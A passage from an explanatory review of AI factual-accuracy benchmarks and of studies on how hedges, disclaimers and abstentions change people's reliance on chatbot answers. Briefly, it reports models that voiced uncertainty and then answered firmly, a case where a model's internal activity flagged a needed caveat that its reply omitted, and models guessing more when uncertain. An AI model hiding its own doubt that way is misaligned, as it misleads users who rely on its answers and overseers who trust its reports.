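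The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score, and the remaining responses are abstentions and partial answers. The table gives the results for Fable 5.2 and for two models on earlier versions of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, each at its highest listed effort setting. The results are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Model and date of scores | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Right among definite answers |
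|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first half of 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September to November 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, after November 9, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 87% |

Scores have risen fast since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, when even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so their removal can't explain the rise. But more knowledge accounts for much of the gain. Fable 5.2 made half as many errors as Fable 5.1 while giving a definite answer about equally often. When Fable 5.2 didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer about 12 times out of 21, and otherwise abstained or answered in part.

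Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model failed to get right. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rates in late 2026, at 4% each, compared with roughly 57% for Fable 5.2. A low rate can make a model's definite answers very reliable. If a model with a 4% rate got half of the questions right, it would get only two in 100 wrong, and 96% of its definite answers would be right.

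A model that can answer almost no questions correctly can also have the same hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, placed third with 8%. If a model with that rate got 5% of the questions right, it would get nearly 8% wrong, so most of its definite answers would be false. The hallucination rate also doesn't measure how often a model declines questions it could have answered correctly, and it needs to be read together with accuracy.

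Newer models do not always admit ignorance more often. In June 2026, *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding hallucinations. That summer, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor on the benchmark, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The Decoder noted that the rate rose because the model answered more often when uncertain.

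Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes a similar change. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score of 57 was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. If the two models knew about equally much, the extra answers must have been right roughly half the time, which is the break-even point for a one-point penalty. The benchmark is indifferent between the two models, but someone asking about medicines, for whom a wrong answer costs far more than no answer, should prefer the one that abstains more. (Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, a net score of only 43, so scores from different testers are not interchangeable.)

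These scores come from models answering deliberately hard questions without web search, and they count only abstentions, not hedged answers. A user can't infer from them how often a chatbot with a search tool will be wrong about an everyday matter.

### What a user can infer from a hedge, and from its absence

How much a hedge should lower a user's confidence depends on the ratio of how often the system hedges when it is wrong to how often it hedges when it is right. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 of 100 questions right and hedges 40% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. That 20-point difference is towards the upper end of what Kumaran found for abstentions.

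| | Right | Wrong | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 12 | 16 | 57% |
| Plain answers | 48 | 24 | 33% |
| All answers | 60 | 40 | 40% |

Hedged answers are wrong 57% of the time, compared with 40% for all answers. This justifies checking a hedged answer but not rejecting it unread, since 12 of the 28 hedged answers are right. Answers without a hedge are still wrong 33% of the time, and they account for most of the errors. Unless a system hedges most of its errors, a missing hedge is weaker evidence that an answer is right than a hedge is that it is wrong.

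The two rates depend on the system and its instructions. If a company adds a caution to its chatbot's system prompt, users may see twice as many admissions without any change in the chatbot's knowledge. Users therefore can't conclude from less frequent "I'm not sure" answers that one chatbot has more knowledge than another. Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models admit ignorance at very different rates. A plain answer from Fable 5.2 deserves trust because the model has broad knowledge, while one from a Gemini 4 model deserves trust because those models tend not to guess.

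An unqualified answer can also hide doubt that was present earlier in the process. The reasoning models that voiced uncertainty and then answered firmly are one example. Anthropic also found cases in which its model's internal activity indicated that a caveat mattered but the response left it out. Anthropic's cases came from conversations that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly with an early version of Mythos 5.1, so they show that such omissions occur but not how common they are.

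A good record on facts does not carry over to judgement either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card for the newest Claude models, which describes a biology exercise with expert teams. The model was very capable at reviewing literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", and it overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work. Its high score on factual questions therefore gives a researcher little reason to believe it when it says, without hedging, that an idea is original.

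## How hedges and disclaimers change reliance on the answers they accompany

People who see a hedge can reject the answer, check it, or ignore the hedge. In most experiments, researchers write the hedges and decide which answers include them, so these hedges can be much better or much worse at marking errors than a real chatbot's.

### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory and a quick search would not settle. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine, "AI system A", but generated by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose the questions so that four of these answers were right and four wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the web themselves before giving a single final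 answer.

One of four groups saw the AI's answers without hedges. A second group saw the same answers with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", added to half of them. For a third group, the added hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group worked without the AI. The hedged answers were chosen at random, so they were no more likely to be wrong than the plain ones.

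| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final answers correct | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 35.3% |

(The group without the AI could not accept anything, so its figures show how often people reached the same answer on their own. The percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last two columns don't average exactly to the first.)

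First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9, both statistically significant changes. Impersonal hedges moved both figures in the same direction, but not significantly. The last two columns come from an exploratory analysis that Kim and colleagues had not planned in advance. They suggest that accuracy rose entirely because participants accepted fewer wrong answers. With first-person hedges, the acceptance rate was 15 points lower for wrong answers and no lower for right ones, so discrimination, the gap between the two rates, rose from 21.5 to 38 points.

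The hedges had this effect even though they carried no information about errors. A blanket shift in reliance can't explain it, because the AI was right exactly half the time, and at that rate such a shift leaves final accuracy unchanged. To do better, participants needed a more reliable source than the AI, and they had the web. The group without the AI nearly always searched. It got 74.2% of the questions right, the highest of the four groups, and spent less time on each question than the group with plain answers.

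The hedges led some people to turn to other sources. In the first-person group, participants said they had done their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones, and had relied on the AI's answer for 57% of the hedged ones and 73% of the plain ones. So the hedges helped by moving people from a source that was right half the time to sources that served them better, and checking those sources let people tell right answers from wrong ones.

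Hedges look less helpful when hedged and plain answers are compared within the same group. First-person hedges lowered acceptance of right answers from about 93% to 89%, and of wrong answers from 56% to 48%. Impersonal hedges lowered acceptance of right answers from 95% to 83%, and of wrong answers from 67% to 52%. This is close to a blanket drop in acceptance, and final accuracy was about the same on hedged answers as on plain ones. Much of the first-person group's advantage over the control group therefore also appeared on answers without a hedge.

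These within-group rates also show why the result might not carry over to a better advisor. Suppose an advisor is right 90% of the time and people respond to impersonal hedges at the same rates. On plain answers, final accuracy would be

0.9 × 94.8% + 0.1 × 32.8% = 88.6%

and on hedged answers it would be

0.9 × 83.1% + 0.1 × 48.0% = 79.6%

If hedges were placed at random, an impersonal hedge would help only if the advisor was right less than about 57% of the time, and a first-person hedge only if it was right less than about 69% of the time. These thresholds are rough, and people might react differently to an advisor they know is good. But a company could not assume from this experiment that adding "I'm not sure" at random to a mostly accurate chatbot's answers would improve its users' decisions.

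The wording of the hedge also affected how participants viewed the system. First-person hedges produced the most accurate decisions, but participants who saw them were less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale) than those who saw plain answers (3.25). Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness (3.36). When asked why the system expressed doubt, 21% of the first-person group blamed its own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

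### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Real hedges are supposed to reflect the system's own uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how much of a model's internal confidence its answers convey to readers. They measured that confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions with an AI's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

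In the first experiment, participants read explanations in the models' default style. Their estimates matched the models' accuracy less closely than the models' internal confidence did, a difference that Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. On the exam questions, the gap arose mainly because participants overestimated how often the models were right. There was also a discrimination gap, meaning that participants were worse than the models' internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Participants had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for internal confidence. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were wrong.

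In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write each answer in nine versions, which combined one of three openings ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants saw each question in only one version. For all three models, participants' confidence in the answer rose with each step up in stated certainty. Their confidence also rose with each step from no explanation to a short one to a long one, but the extra text made them no better at spotting errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A long, fluent explanation can therefore offset some of the confidence lost to a hedge.

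The opening phrases in this experiment did not depend on the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of phrases that did, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In this subset, both gaps were narrower than with the default explanations for all three models, and participants could tell somewhat better which answers to believe.

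Yet matching the wording to the model's confidence did not change how accurately participants answered the exam questions themselves. Across the exam-question experiments, they followed the AI 82% of the time. When they departed from it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. These were specialist questions, and participants had only their own knowledge and the AI's response to rely on. Someone who correctly concludes that the AI's answer is wrong still has three options left and may not know which to pick.

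In Kim and colleagues' study, participants could search the web, and the hedges improved their answers. The two results are consistent if a hedge improves decisions only when the user can consult a better source.

The researchers filtered the data afterwards, so participants never used a system with well-matched hedges. They had no chance to learn that "I am not sure" was worth heeding, because in the answers they saw, it often wasn't. The benefit might be larger with a system that had proved reliable. But it might be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose questions across the whole range of model confidence. This made doubtful answers more common than they would normally be, so there were more errors for matched wording to reveal.

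### The same hedge in the right and wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested the placement of hedges directly, using a puzzle in which a human "Helper" sees the target pattern and tells an AI "Worker" which pieces to place. The Helper can't see the pieces or the board. If the Helper asks for "the pink piece" and there are two, the Worker may place the wrong one and report success. Poelitz and colleagues use "referential uncertainty" for doubt about which object a description means.

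The 210 participants read recorded exchanges from the Helper's side. After each Worker message, they judged how likely it was that the Worker had chosen the intended piece and said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The Worker was right only about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves:

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Discrimination |
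|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

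With the original messages, participants could not tell which moves were wrong. A precise description of the piece cut their acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones almost unchanged. The message still contained no admission of doubt and sounded as confident as before, but participants could now compare the description with what the Helper had asked for. A medical chatbot could similarly state which medicine and dose it has assumed, so that the user can notice a mistake.

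In the third row, the researchers used the correct answers to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Participants then judged the moves about as well as participants who could see the board. It is less certain that the hedges added a benefit than that the description alone helped. Adding the hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, but this was barely statistically significant, and the gain in discrimination was not significant after the strictest correction for the number of comparisons.

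A real system can't consult the correct answers, so the hedges in the fourth row, which had the same wording, appeared whenever the model's stated beliefs about which piece the Helper meant were spread widely enough across the candidates. This signal barely distinguished wrong moves from right ones in the study. Of the 42 moves it flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, but so were about 64% of all moves. Compared with the description alone, the hedges lowered acceptance of flagged wrong moves from 57% to 41% and of flagged right moves from 87% to 49%.

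Both sets of hedges made the Worker sound equally unsure, but discrimination was 27 points lower with the model's own hedges than with the other set. It was also lower than with the description alone, although that difference could be due to chance. The hedges that models produce unprompted are only a little more informative. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56. The third row is therefore best read as an upper limit on what hedging could achieve, and current chatbots are far from reaching it.

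Participants in this study couldn't look anything up or see the outcome of their choices. With a live system, they might have responded to a misplaced hedge by asking which piece the Worker had picked, then accepted the move. The experiment counts that question as a failure to accept a right move, though asking it would have taken only a few seconds. A misplaced hedge wastes more time in medicine or law, where checking an answer can take an hour.

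### How much doubt to express, and about what

Hedges can also vary in strength. In a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee, 156 people played Codenames, a game of guessing which words on a board a clue refers to. They received simulated advice from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty in words. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest with medium uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate.

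Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence in an answer rises steadily with its stated certainty. But they asked how likely one answer was to be right, while Xu and colleagues measured a player's overall experience of an assistant. People may well believe a firm answer more than a mildly hedged one and still prefer the assistant that hedges.

The result is hard to use as a guide to warranted trust because medium hedges increased trust in accurate and inaccurate advice alike, as an attractive interface does. Players also performed better with medium hedges, which suggests some practical benefit, but a game score doesn't show whether they took more good advice or rejected more bad advice. Players noticed differences in how well the hedges matched the AI's accuracy, and Xu and colleagues recommend putting accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak.

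A long answer can contain several claims, some much shakier than others, so it seems natural to mark the doubtful parts individually. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 participants and eight medical questions of the kind that Kim and colleagues had used, again with an AI that was right on half. One group saw no signs of uncertainty. The others saw the same answers with one of three displays:

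- a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer;
- a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score;
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

The most detailed display, the shaded words, raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Participants accepted more of the right answers (89% instead of 83%) and more of the wrong ones (57% instead of 52%). That is a blanket shift towards trust, produced by a display meant to make people careful. Accuracy didn't change significantly, as one would expect with an AI that was right half the time. (A second set of estimates in the same paper gives the group without a display a lower rate for wrong answers, 47%, which would make the shading look slightly worse.)

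Part of the problem may be that word probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, not whether the statement is true. A model can split probability between two words that mean the same thing, and it can give high probability to the words of a false statement. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured readers about individual parts of an answer. If so, this resembles the implied truth effect, with readers taking unshaded words as approved. Some participants found that the shading showed them where to look, but others called it "visual noise".

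The diagram of arguments did not raise agreement, but it made people check less. Participants clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. They were also less sure of their own answers. They seem to have examined the AI's account of its doubts instead of other sources. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, which suggests that checking had not been catching many errors in this experiment. The same display could lower accuracy considerably where outside sources are more helpful.

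None of the displays changed participants' stated confidence in the AI's answers, perhaps because they were already wary. Without any display, they agreed with the AI 67.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% in Kim and colleagues' 2023 control group. The figures are not strictly comparable because the answers and participants differed. But the 2026 participants were university-educated and had used chatbots before, and many said they checked because earlier chatbot answers had been wrong. People who already doubt an AI have less to learn from a general sign of uncertainty than from one that points to a particular error.

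### Disclaimers

Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, three of them wrong, and the user has time to check three. If all ten carry the same disclaimer, a user who picks three at random will find 0.9 errors on average. If the chatbot hedges only three answers and two of those are wrong, a user who checks the hedged ones will find two errors.

Disclaimers could still make people check answers more, as Kim and colleagues' random hedges did. Without extra checking, disclaimers will probably cause at most a general loss of belief, like the one that followed Clayton and colleagues' warning about misleading articles. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Metzger, Miller and others in which statements about a language model's limitations reduced excessive trust in chatbots.

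In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) claims the opposite, that AI disclaimers make users overconfident because users take them as a sign of honesty. This is plausible, but the study could not have established it. Its 52 respondents gave 378 sets of ratings to short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. Respondents rated how much they trusted each paragraph, how likely it was to be correct and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

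Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy, so a high trust rating for a sound paragraph is not overconfidence. Measuring it requires some answers known to be right and some known to be wrong. This study gave respondents only general guidance, with no errors to accept or reject and no decisions to make.

The data don't establish the weaker claim, that disclaimers raise trust, either. The obvious test is to compare trust in the paragraphs about AI with and without a disclaimer, but Todkar reports trust by subject and by the presence of persuasive language, not by disclaimer. The paragraphs about AI had the lowest average trust, 3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for finance and 4.15 for medicine. Because the subjects differed, these averages are weak evidence that disclaimers either raise or lower trust.

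Todkar does report influence ratings by disclaimer, but they can't measure a warning's effect very well, because respondents who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average. The highest average, for disclaimers in bold, was 3.40, and the differences between placements were not statistically significant. The evidence for "banner blindness", the habit of overlooking familiar notices, comes from the same ratings, which averaged 3.11 for banners on AI paragraphs and 3.12 for no disclaimer.

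The evidence for the paradox itself comes from answers to open-ended questions. One respondent said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased their confidence. Such answers show that some people react this way, but not how many do or whether they outnumber those who become more careful. Kim and colleagues found similar readings of hedges, such as the view that the system wanted "to appear more human", but only from a few of the 186 participants in their hedging groups. Todkar calls the study exploratory and acknowledges that the sample was small, mostly young and highly educated, and that ratings can't substitute for measuring behaviour.

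### Which studies found better discrimination

Three of the experiments report how often people accepted right and wrong answers, so their effects can be compared. The figures below are changes in percentage points, calculated from the published rates.

| Comparison | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: group with first-person hedges against group with none | +1.7 | −14.8 | +16.5 |
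| Kim and colleagues: answers with first-person hedges against plain answers, same group | −3.7 | −8.4 | +4.7 |
| Kim and colleagues: answers with impersonal hedges against plain answers, same group | −11.7 | −15.2 | +3.5 |
| Poelitz and colleagues: description against original message | −0.4 | −21.2 | +20.8 |
| Poelitz and colleagues: hedges on wrong moves only against description alone | −4.9 | −20.7 | +15.8 |
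| Poelitz and colleagues: hedges from the model's own uncertainty against description alone | −18.5 | −6.9 | −11.6 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: shaded words against no display | +5.9 | +5.6 | +0.3 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: diagram of arguments against no display | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: single score against no display | −6.1 | +3.4 | −9.5 |

Describing the chosen piece, which does not admit ignorance, produced the clearest gain in discrimination between correct and incorrect advice. Adding hedges to wrong moves improved discrimination further, but placing them required an answer key. Steyvers and colleagues also found better discrimination when the wording matched the model's confidence, though only in participants' probability estimates, not in the answers they chose.

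Kim and colleagues' experiment supports two different conclusions, which may be why others disagree about what it found. Poelitz and colleagues cite it as a case in which hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. That fairly describes the comparison between hedged and plain answers within a group, where hedging mostly reduced acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. It does not fit the comparison with the control group, where accuracy rose by 9 points. This larger gain is evidence that hedges can lead to better decisions, but it depended on participants being able to consult the web and on the AI being wrong often enough that doing so helped.

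Word shading is the purest example of a blanket shift, and it increased trust. The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty look worse than a blanket shift because they put people off right moves more than wrong ones. But with about 42 participants in each group, it is uncertain whether these hedges made people worse at telling right moves from wrong ones. The apparent harm from a single score is also uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant sign that any of their displays changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

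It is still unclear whether moderate hedging and disclaimers produce warranted trust or blanket trust. To find out, researchers would have to show participants right and wrong answers from a current chatbot, with its hedges left in, removed or replaced by a disclaimer, and record which answers the participants act on.

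## What users do with a question the AI declines to answer

A user can still follow a hedged answer. When the AI declines to answer, the user has to decide alone, look elsewhere or leave the question open. The user avoids a suggestion that might have been wrong but also loses any help it would have given.

Take the questions an AI is inclined to withhold. Suppose people get a share *u* of them right with no suggestion, *r* with a right suggestion and *v* with a wrong one. Showing the suggestions raises accuracy only if the share of them that are right exceeds

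(*u* − *v*) / (*r* − *v*)

If wrong suggestions do a lot of harm and right ones do little good, the AI must be right on most of the questions it is unsure about before its suggestions are worth showing.

### The harm from wrong suggestions

In *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023), 108 participants decided whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Most phrases were clear, but ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". A fictitious program suggested the correct label for every clear phrase. For the ambiguous ones, it gave one group correct labels, another group no labels and a third group wrong labels. Participants then rated the program on seven-point scales.

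| Labels on ambiguous phrases | Accuracy on those phrases | Rated competence | Rated trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 76% | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| None | 69% | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong | 42% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Compared with abstention, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 27 points, while right labels raised it by only 7, a gain that was not statistically significant. By these figures, the program should abstain unless it would label at least 27/34, or about 79%, of ambiguous phrases correctly. This is a rough estimate, since no participant saw a mixture of right and wrong labels on the ambiguous phrases.

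Many participants, including 56% of those who saw wrong labels, denied that the labels had affected them. If that 56% were all right, the other 44% would account for the group's entire loss of accuracy and would have got only about 8% of the ambiguous phrases right. It is more likely that many people followed the labels without realising it. Users can't easily correct for an influence they don't notice, which is a reason to withhold a doubtful suggestion instead of relying on them to discount it.

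The ratings of competence and trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 36 people in each, the study could have missed a modest drop in ratings for abstaining, but it found no sign of a large one. Participants trusted the program that mislabelled every ambiguous phrase about as much as the one that made no mistakes. That is blanket trust, though they could hardly have spotted errors on ambiguous phrases.

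Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, separated two things that the abstaining program had combined: hiding the suggestion and telling the user that the AI had abstained. They used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, where an AI sorts pictures with animals from empty ones and passes the hardest 1% to people. The 198 participants each judged 80 of these hard pictures. The researchers chose them so that the AI's own prediction was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 pictures with each of four messages:

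| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The two approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

Participants did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the deferral as a sign that the picture was hard and therefore concentrated, although the study did not measure time or effort. If so, an abstention can be useful even when it gives no information about the answer.

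Predictions lowered accuracy overall because, compared with no message, a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points and a right one raised it by only 5.1. The same pictures tended to be difficult for people and the AI, so when the AI was right, many participants already agreed with it and its prediction could help them little. By these figures, predictions would have to be right about 63% of the time to help. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred, including those outside the experiment's set of 80.

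The thresholds of 79% and 63% apply to people who had nothing else to consult. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their particular results would hold for other tasks or for users with more expertise.

### When an answer is available, people stop saying "I don't know"

Participants in those two experiments were asked to judge every item. Outside the laboratory, people can also decide that they don't know, and they are much less likely to decide this when an AI gives them an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone received the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The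 researchers had picked questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

In Study 1 the model answered live, and in the others participants saw answers it had given earlier. Participants chose whether to ask for advice, except in Study 4, where it appeared automatically. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

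| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

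With AI advice available, participants answered nearly every question but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers as well as many admissions of ignorance. In Study 2, the only one to measure confidence, the advice also raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when money was at stake.

Money made participants somewhat more careful. In Study 3, they read a reminder of the payment rule before every question. Those with the AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. They also said "I don't know" more often, but still far less than people without the AI. Under the payment rule, they would have lost nothing by declining all six questions, but they lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with half a cent for people without the AI.

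Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payments on people's willingness to say "I don't know". They found no significant evidence of this in any of the three studies. When payments did raise that willingness, they raised it by similar amounts with and without the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues are too harsh on the participants when they argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, following it cannot count as sensible delegation. The participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions to trip up the model, and someone who has usually found chatbots right has good reason to accept an answer about a film. The experiments show that people didn't detect the errors and gave up their own doubts when an answer was available, but not how people respond to an AI that is usually right, or that abstains when it is likely to be wrong.

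If the model had abstained on these questions, participants might have gone back to saying "I don't know" about as often as people without the AI. That assumes people behave the same way when an AI abstains as when they have no AI.

### How people interpret a missing verdict

To estimate the benefits of abstention, developers often use records of people working alone to predict what users will do when the AI abstains. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this approach with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause the condition, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. For every patient, an AI gave a separate score for each cause.

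The clinicians treated three simulated patients without the AI and then six with it. One group saw every score. For the other group, the researchers replaced all the wrong scores, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The results for the decisions on which the AI's score was wrong or withheld were as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Unneeded treatment given | Needed treatment missed |
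|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores returned unneeded treatment to its rate without the AI, but clinicians still missed needed treatments as often as when they saw wrong scores. For patients who had the condition, the hidden score would usually have indicated that it was unlikely, and clinicians who saw only the deferral message acted much as if they had seen that score.

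Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean "no diagnosis", even though everyone in this group had to confirm beforehand that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Or the causes with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue might also explain some of the rise in missed treatments. But fatigue would not explain why withholding incorrect scores reduced only one of the two kinds of error, because both AI groups saw their cases at the same stage.

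Silence can also count in favour of a claim. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, asked Americans whether they believed 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines, and another also saw a fact-check of each by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's verdicts were:

| | Judged true | Judged false | Unsure |
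|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| False headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

People who saw the fact-checks were 9 percentage points more likely to believe the two false headlines with an "unsure" verdict. In a separate group asked about sharing, those who saw the fact-checks were 10 points more likely to say they would share these headlines.

One explanation is that people took the lack of a "false" verdict as a sign of truth, a version of the implied truth effect. Here, that inference would usually have been correct, because 13 of the 15 headlines with an "unsure" verdict were true. A reader who knew this should have raised their belief in any such headline from 50% to 87%.

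But participants' belief in the 13 true headlines that also received an "unsure" verdict hardly changed. The wording may be a better explanation. When unsure, ChatGPT often began with "It is possible that" and repeated the claim before saying it had no information. A reader could easily take this as mild support. A reply that began with the lack of information might not have the same effect, but the experiment did not compare wordings.

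The result comes from only two headlines and an analysis that DeVerna and colleagues had not planned in advance. The increase in belief could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 points. DeVerna and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which readers took an uncertain fact-check as a sign that the claim was false. So a withheld verdict can clearly influence belief, but it is unclear whether it usually raises or lowers it.

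An abstention also leaves the user with more work, but users don't always find the task harder. Clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied financial decisions in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Participants who considered themselves experts found the tasks less taxing when the AI sometimes gave no advice, while other participants reported no difference.

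### Where people go after an abstention

In everyday work, people can rephrase a question or try another source when an AI declines to answer. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of AVA, an AI research assistant for policy and development work, with more than 2,200 participants in 116 countries between May and August 2025. AVA answers only from World Bank reports. If the reports don't support an answer, it replies that it doesn't know, explains why and suggests other ways to ask.

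AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions at first, when its library held only about 50 reports. The rate fell below 10% after the World Bank expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports in July. Of the 20 users the researchers interviewed, one kept rephrasing until AVA gave an answer, another said they would turn to Google if AVA kept declining, and a third found "I don't know" a "rude" reply. Most welcomed that reply in high-stakes work, where they preferred no answer to an invented one.

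Some users treated an abstention as a finding, a sign that research on the subject was missing. One called it "half of the answer". This inference depends on how much of the research AVA's library covers. When AVA had 50 reports, an abstention was almost no evidence about the state of research, and even with 4,000 it showed only that those World Bank reports didn't cover the question. A user could have concluded that research didn't exist when it was only missing from the library.

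The interviews turned up reactions that an experiment with fixed choices would miss, but they can't show how common those reactions are or whether they led to better decisions. The interviewees were volunteers who had answered a survey, and the interviewer was an intern at the World Bank, which built AVA. About 73% of users came for only one session, and users who left after an early "I don't know" were less likely to be interviewed. Nobody checked whether the person who turned to Google found a correct answer there.

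The study's randomly chosen comparison group had no access to AVA. People offered access reported saving no more time at work than this group did, and even a clear difference would have reflected the effect of the whole tool. To isolate the effect of declining to answer, the researchers would have needed a second version of AVA that answered every question.

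## What admissions of ignorance do to trust in the remaining answers

Comparing AVA with a version that answered every question would also have shown whether declining some questions makes people believe a system's other answers more or less. Two experiments published in 2026 made this comparison with other systems. One asked people how accurate the remaining answers seemed, and the other recorded whether people followed the remaining advice.

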